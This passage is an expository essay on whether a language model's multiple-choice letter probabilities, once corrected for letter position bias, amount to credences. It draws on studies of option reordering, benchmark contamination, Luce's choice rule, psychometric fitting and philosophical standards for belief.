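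The estimate also has sampling error. If the true share is 0.8 and the samples are independent, the standard error is 0.2 with four samples, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100. Taking the same number of samples from each rotation, such as five from each of the four rotations of a four-option question, keeps the letters exactly balanced and usually reduces the error a little.

The temperature affects what the share means. At a temperature of one, the share estimates the model's probability of giving the answer. At temperature zero, the model nearly always repeats itself in a given order, so the share is mostly the fraction of orders in which the model picks that content. A model that always gives *x* in three rotations and always gives *y* in the fourth gets a share of 0.75 for *x*, and so does a model that gives *x* three times out of four in every rotation. Repeating the question in one fixed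 order tells these two apart.

Even a few votes are useful for ranking answers. Khan and colleagues counted how many of four cyclic orders agreed with the averaged answer. This count had an AUROC of 0.70 for the smaller 16-bit model and 0.80 for the larger one, slightly above the AUROC of the top probability from a single order. For the 4-bit version of the smaller model, the count reached 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the single-order probability. But four votes can express only a few levels of confidence, and a share of three quarters is not necessarily a 75% chance of being right. That has to be checked against labelled questions.

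Voting can also improve accuracy. Hanna and Feng, who had no access to full probabilities, had each model reason through every cyclic order of the options and took a majority vote over its answers. Compared with reasoning once, voting raised MMLU accuracy from 86.8% to 90.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 75.3% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.6% to 70.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 mini stayed at about 89%.

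## Deciding whether the corrected distribution is a credence

Zheng and colleagues say that the distribution left after removing the letter prior reflects the model's "true belief about the option content". They rewrite each letter probability as the joint probability of a letter and a content, and interpret factoring it as assuming that the model has independent beliefs about the letters and the contents. "Belief" is therefore an interpretation of the formula, and none of their experiments measured a belief, though their results could still support the interpretation.

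1. A model's letter preference is a stable trait. Small samples give similar estimates of it, and an estimate from one subject works on others.
2. Removing the preference makes more answers correct.
3. What remains goes with the text of an option, wherever in the list the option appears.
4. So what remains is the model's degree of belief in each answer.

### What the premises support

The stability of the letter preference is little evidence about the content distribution, because the correction removes that preference. The content distribution still includes every influence on the answer that does not depend on the letter. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit of the longer of two options, regardless of what they say. If the options are equally good, the longer one gets a probability of 0.62 at either letter, so reordering the options does not reveal the error and correcting for a letter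 prior does not remove it.

The letter preference does not behave like a belief, which supports removing it. If gpt-3.5-turbo favoured some letters because it expected examiners to put the answers there, telling it that the options had been shuffled should have weakened the preference. Zheng and colleagues added this to the prompt and asked the model to consider the options without bias, but RStd rose from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC. Although this test covered only one model and one wording, the result fits a habit of answering better than a belief about where examiners put answers.

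Dividing out the prior produces a small but real gain in accuracy, of about half a point to one point. A gain would also appear if the remainder were any signal that correlates with correct answers, such as how often an option's wording occurs near the question's wording in the training data. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether the remainder is a credence.

The claim that what remains after the correction follows the options' contents has the best support. Llama-30B's four accuracies in the answer-moving test add up to 2.14, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the contents, so even a strongly biased model was mostly responding to them. But a model can do that without judging whether the options answer the question.

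### Right answers without the question

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* takes its legal questions from a public bank of 11,990 exam items for Ukrainian judges. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses "minor", not "various", so a model that has learned the code's wording can pick the correct option without seeing the question.

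The test hides the question, puts the correct option at each letter in turn, and adds up the four accuracies. The last column gives the accuracy on the same 400 items with the question shown and the options in their original order.

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies, question hidden | Mean accuracy, question hidden | Accuracy, question shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 57.8% |
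| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 95.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 shows how independent the two effects are. With the question hidden, it chose the last position 45% of the time and the first 8%, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct answer was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. Rotating the options would remove this position preference but leave the extra 0.427 in the content distribution. GPT-5.6's sum without the question is nearly as high as llama-30B's with it, though the two models took different exams.

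Deleting the guessable items does not solve the problem for every model. The study dropped the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of those correctly with the question hidden.

Two studies give different accounts of where the signal comes from. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that many models beat random guessing on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. The effect correlated strongly with data contamination, meaning test material had leaked into the training data, while the position of the options and the popularity of the answers mattered much less. The legal study tested for such recall by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those items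 without the question than at answering the rest. Both findings can be right, since they concern different tests.

A model that remembers an answer key through contamination may have no view about the law at all. A model that recognises "minor everyday transactions" as legal language has something much closer to a belief, but the belief is that the code grants such a right to somebody. Neither is a degree of belief that the option answers the question. A researcher can measure how much the question matters by computing the content distribution with and without it. GPT-5.6 is about 45 points more accurate with the question, so most of what it knows about the answers to these items depends on seeing the question.

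### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

The factorization describes only the network's outputs, so even a perfect fit would not show that the network holds two separate quantities and multiplies them. The corrected probability also depends on which mechanism we assume. For example, two different rules exactly produce the probabilities that the earlier model gave *x*, 0.903 at A and 0.632 at B.

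| | Multiplying | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Multiply a letter prior of 0.7 and 0.3 by the content distribution and rescale | Give 27.1% of the probability to A regardless, and divide the rest by content |
| Content probability of *x* | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| Reading for *x* at A | 0.903 | 0.271 + 0.729 × 0.867 = 0.903 |
| Reading for *x* at B | 0.632 | 0.729 × 0.867 = 0.632 |

Other blends also fit, and if some of the habit's share goes to B, the content probability of *x* can be anything from 0.867 to 1. With three or more options, the two rules make different predictions, because multiplying adds effects on the logarithmic scale and blending adds them on the probability scale. Data from all the rotations can therefore show which rule fits better. If blending does, the content probability is still known only within a range, because an even spread over the letters could come from a habit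 that favours no letter or from content that favours no answer.

Someone who wants a credence to be a state of the network will want researchers to look for it there. Some researchers have traced letter preferences in small models to particular attention heads, which suggests that the preference has its own components, but they did not identify a matching state for content. Ok and colleagues say that their analysis describes the observable effects of option order, not the mechanisms that produce them. Someone who only wants a number that predicts answers can use either rule, as long as they state which one the number is based on.

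### What an average over orders describes

Where interactions remain, the supposed belief depends on which answer orders are used. In the example where *y* gains from following *x*, one cyclic class gives *y* a content probability of 0.58, the other gives 0.33, and all six orders together give 0.45. The outputs provide no basis for treating any one of these as the model's real belief.

A person whose stated confidence varies between 0.78 and 0.82 still has a fairly definite credence, so a similarly narrow spread across answer orders does not rule one out. The comparison fails when one set of orders makes *y* the clear favourite and another produces a three-way tie.

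A related objection applies even when all sets of orders agree. The network runs separately on each order, keeping nothing from the other runs, and a researcher then computes the average. Zheng and colleagues compare order averaging to a "mixture of experts", where each expert is the same model facing a different order. The average need not be a credence the model holds in any run, just as a panel's average forecast need not be the opinion of any member.

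Unlike a panel of experts, the runs all use the same model weights. If the factorization held exactly, every run would have the same content distribution, and averaging would recover it. So the average describes a state common to the runs only to the extent that the factorization fits the question. Dividing the letter probabilities from a single run by an estimated prior avoids the panel objection, but that prior may be wrong for the question.

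Keeling and Street ask for an independent reason to expect an average to reveal a model's credences, both for repeated sampling and for different wordings of one question. For option order, the factorization partly supplies such a reason. It explains why averaging the logarithms isolates the part of the output that does not depend on the letter, but it gives no reason to call that part a credence.

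### Answers that are stable and wrong

An answer that stays the same under every reordering looks more like a belief than one that changes. The reversal method produces many such answers, but in the tests by Ok and colleagues, about two in five of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong.

About two-thirds of the wrong options that won were among the model's top two in every prompt, which suggests they did not win by accident. On about two in five of these questions, the model had picked a wrong option in every rotation before averaging, but not always the same one. The model was also less decided on these questions. In the original order, the gap between its two highest letter probabilities averaged 0.42, compared with 0.48 for questions that settled on the correct answer and 0.60 for questions that had kept one wrong answer from the start.

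A wrong answer can still reflect a belief. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a false belief, and a model that picks the same wrong option in every order may have one too. Questions that became stable only through averaging are harder to interpret, because the model had been changing its answer and the consistency came from the method. Stability is evidence about the model only where the method has not imposed it. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders is the extreme case. It returns the same content whichever order someone supplies, so its flip rate is zero by construction, and would be zero even for a model that chose its answer to each order at random and then repeated those answers.

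### Luce's choice rule and the dropped option

The content distribution covers the options in the list and nothing else, so it can change when the list does. Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, says how it should change if each option has a fixed appeal. Every option *i* has a positive weight *v*<sub>i</sub>, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is its share of the total weight:

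$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

The ratio between two options therefore does not depend on what else is on offer.

The factorization is Luce's rule with a multiplier for each letter, a formula economists also use to model shoppers' choices. In *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare two models of a customer choosing from a displayed list. One gives product *i* at place *k* the attraction *v*<sub>i</sub>*θ*<sub>k</sub>, which takes N + K numbers for N products and K places. The other uses a separate number for each pairing of product and place, or N × K in total. Data from about 400,000 hotel searches on Expedia favoured the second model. Clicks varied with position in clearly different ways for hotels with one or two stars and hotels with four or five, so a single multiplier per place could not describe both. Human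 choices therefore break the factorization too, but this does not mean that hotel guests have no preferences.

Dropping an option tests whether the content distribution obeys Luce's rule. Suppose a question about radiators has a content distribution of 0.50 for "heat", 0.30 for "light", 0.15 for "solar" and 0.05 for "electrical". If we remove "electrical" and ask again in all the rotations of the shorter list, Luce's rule predicts 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Coherent credences require the same numbers, because someone who learns only that the answer is among the remaining three should divide each credence by 0.95. If "heat" and "light" had equal probabilities instead, their relative probabilities would depend on which other options were listed.

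Adding an option is a sharper test than dropping one, because Luce's rule and coherence disagree about the result. If "thermal energy" is added beside "heat" and is equally attractive, Luce's rule gives it the same weight, so the two together get 1.00 out of 1.50, or 0.67. But they express the same proposition, so a credence should give them 0.50 between them. A credence therefore passes both tests, while fixed weights pass only the dropping test. The prompt has to specify that any true option counts as correct, since a practised test-taker who expects one right answer may take a matching pair as a sign that both are wrong.

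Zheng and colleagues made two- and three-option versions of their benchmark questions, which the dropping test needs, but used them to measure letter bias. There is reason to expect some failures on the test, because the AnyJev experiment with hidden options suggested that a model compares the options as it reads them.

### Separating sharpness from content

Psychometrics, the statistics of tests, offers a finer division than letter and content. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a psychometric model to the letter probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. The score of language model *j* for the option at place *k* of question *i* is

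$$u_{jik} = s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

Here *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, *c*<sub>ik</sub> is the option's appeal to a model of average ability, and *a*<sub>ik</sub> is how fast that appeal changes with ability. The term *δ*<sub>jk</sub> is the model's preference for the place. The multiplier *s*<sub>j</sub>, called sharpness, spreads all the scores apart or pulls them together, as a temperature does. To account for guessing, the score becomes (1 − *G*)*u*<sub>jik</sub> + *Gρ*<sub>jk</sub>, where *ρ*<sub>jk</sub> is the model's fallback preference for each place and the weight *G* rises from 0 towards 1 as a question gets harder relative to the model's ability. A softmax over the scores gives the probabilities.

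On any one question this has the form of the factorization, with a letter part that varies between questions. A perfect correction for the letter part would leave a softmax of (1 − *G*)*s*<sub>j</sub>(*a*<sub>ik</sub>*θ*<sub>j</sub> + *c*<sub>ik</sub>), which still depends on sharpness and the tendency to guess. If the contents favour *x* over *y* by four to one before sharpness applies, the corrected probability of *x* is 0.67 at a sharpness of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.94 at 2.

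It is not obvious which of these is the credence. Keeling and Street discuss the same difficulty for temperature, which cannot be part of what the model believes because the user sets it. They suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, as the only non-arbitrary value. This deals with the user's setting but not with the sharpness that training has put into the weights. That sharpness affects the model's answers, so it would count as part of the credence for someone who ties credence to behaviour, but someone who ties credence to evidence would remove it, as Fei and colleagues do when they treat it as calibration rather than knowledge.

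Their results do support the idea that letter probabilities carry graded information. The fitted model correctly predicted, in 84.0% of cases, whether a language model would get a held-out question right, against 82.3% for the best method that uses only whether answers were right or wrong. Ability estimates from the wrong options alone ranked the language models almost the same way as estimates from the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.943. The way a language model spreads probability over wrong answers is therefore far from noise. But this is evidence about traits that show up over thousands of questions, and it does not establish that a definite state lies behind the probability a language model gives on any one question.

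The method also separates position from content less securely than reordering the options would. Adding the same amount to every model's preference for A and subtracting it from the appeal of every option listed at A leaves all the scores *u*<sub>jik</sub> unchanged. The method could therefore attribute a bias towards A shared by all 189 models to the appeal of the options listed there.

### Published standards for belief and confidence

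Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something in a language model belief-like, each of which can be met to different degrees. The last column applies these conditions to the corrected distribution.

| Condition | What it requires | The corrected distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Met on many exams, though some right answers need no question |
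| Coherence | Obeys the rules of probability, keeps its value under rewording, and extends to negations and combinations | Sums to one by construction and is fairly stable under reordering; the rest needs separate tests |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | The letter prior transfers between subjects, which concerns the part that the correction removes |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Unknown, since researchers compute it after the model has answered |

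The conditions apply to representations inside the network, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. Economists elicit a person's credences by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about them. Researchers have complete access to the network's internal state, unlike a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs there.

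Herrmann and Levinstein also show why accuracy on a test set can mislead. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a language model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones, and it was over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had found something that coincided with truth on the original statements. On exams, an obvious candidate for such a thing is the option that an examiner would mark as correct, which would differ from the true answer on questions with a mistaken answer key.

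Keeling and Street set a stricter standard. They hold that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences though this is unproven, and that current methods might miss them even if they exist. They don't think internal information about truth is enough to show that a model has credences, because that information could belong to another attitude, such as a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth.

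They also consider ways of turning token probabilities into a credence. The probability of "Yes" leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent ignores "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition. Listed answers avoid most of this, since a letter has few synonyms. Across the 189 models studied by Fei and colleagues, only 0.56% of the probability went to tokens other than the options. But with listed answers, a model can express doubt only by spreading its probability over the letters. The objection about wording also still applies in full, because correcting for order does not address the effect of rephrasing the question.

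Other philosophers require less for belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that language models know things, such as the capital of France, and that knowledge is a kind of belief. In their view, belief differs from other representations because truth is its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective. Herrmann and Levinstein answer the common objection that a language model merely predicts the next word. They argue that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it, since evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural definition close to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. An answer that survives every reordering, whether right or wrong, partly meets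 that definition, although according to the same study, multiple-choice questions limit what a model can express.

By most of these standards, the corrected distribution is a better candidate for a credence than the raw letter probabilities, because it no longer depends on which letter labels each answer, as no credence should. But it has not passed the tests that would distinguish a credence from a stable measure of how attractive each option is.

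### Tests that would persuade a realist, an instrumentalist and a sceptic

A realist takes a credence to be a state inside the network that helps cause its answers, so a persuasive test has to intervene on the network. Herrmann and Levinstein describe experiments that alter a supposed truth signal inside a model and record whether its answers of "True" and "False" change. A version for listed options would place "heat" at each letter in turn, push its internal signal towards falsehood, and measure how far its log probability falls relative to that of "light". If one content state feeds the answer and the letter preference is separate, the fall should be the same at all four letters. Interfering with the parts that carry the letter preference should also change the letters' probabilities without changing the ratios between contents. A realist would also want the altered signal to change what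 the model writes when asked about radiators without a list.

For an instrumentalist, a credence is whatever assignment of numbers best predicts what the model does, so there is no need to ask whether the numbers describe an inner state. We can test the content distribution by estimating it from the cyclic orders and using it to predict new cases, namely the letter probabilities in the reversed list, the choice after an option is dropped, and the answer to a yes-or-no question. The evidence so far supports this reading for short lists with a clear leader. It is weaker for lists of 20 options, where reversal still changed about one answer in six after full averaging.

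An instrumentalist can also check the corrected distribution against the model's decisions, without paying the model, because the costs can fall on the user. Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop 100 euros and passing the case to a person costs 20. A system that minimises expected cost should refund only if its probability that a refund is right exceeds 0.80. A researcher can vary the cost of passing the case on, find the point at which the model switches, and compare the probability implied by that switch with the corrected one. Agreement would be good evidence that the corrected probability functions as a credence in that setting.

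A sceptic who denies that language models have beliefs will not be persuaded by any pattern in the outputs, but might give some weight to the realist's interventions. A sceptic about the methods, such as Keeling and Street, could accept a measurement that works where the right credence is known beforehand. For example, a tester could tell the model that an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones and that someone draws one at random, then ask for the ball's colour with "red" and "blue" as the options. This question has no answer key for the model to remember. If the corrected distribution is a credence, it should give red 0.7, and 0.6 when the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones.

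A model that fails this test will probably do so by answering with its best guess. Someone who is 70% sure of red, and has to name one colour, says "red" every time. A language model may likewise put 0.99 on "red" for any urn with a clear majority of red balls, whatever the order of the options and with no letter preference. Its letter probabilities would then measure how reliably it picks the better option, and dividing out a letter prior would give a cleaner measure of that reliability.
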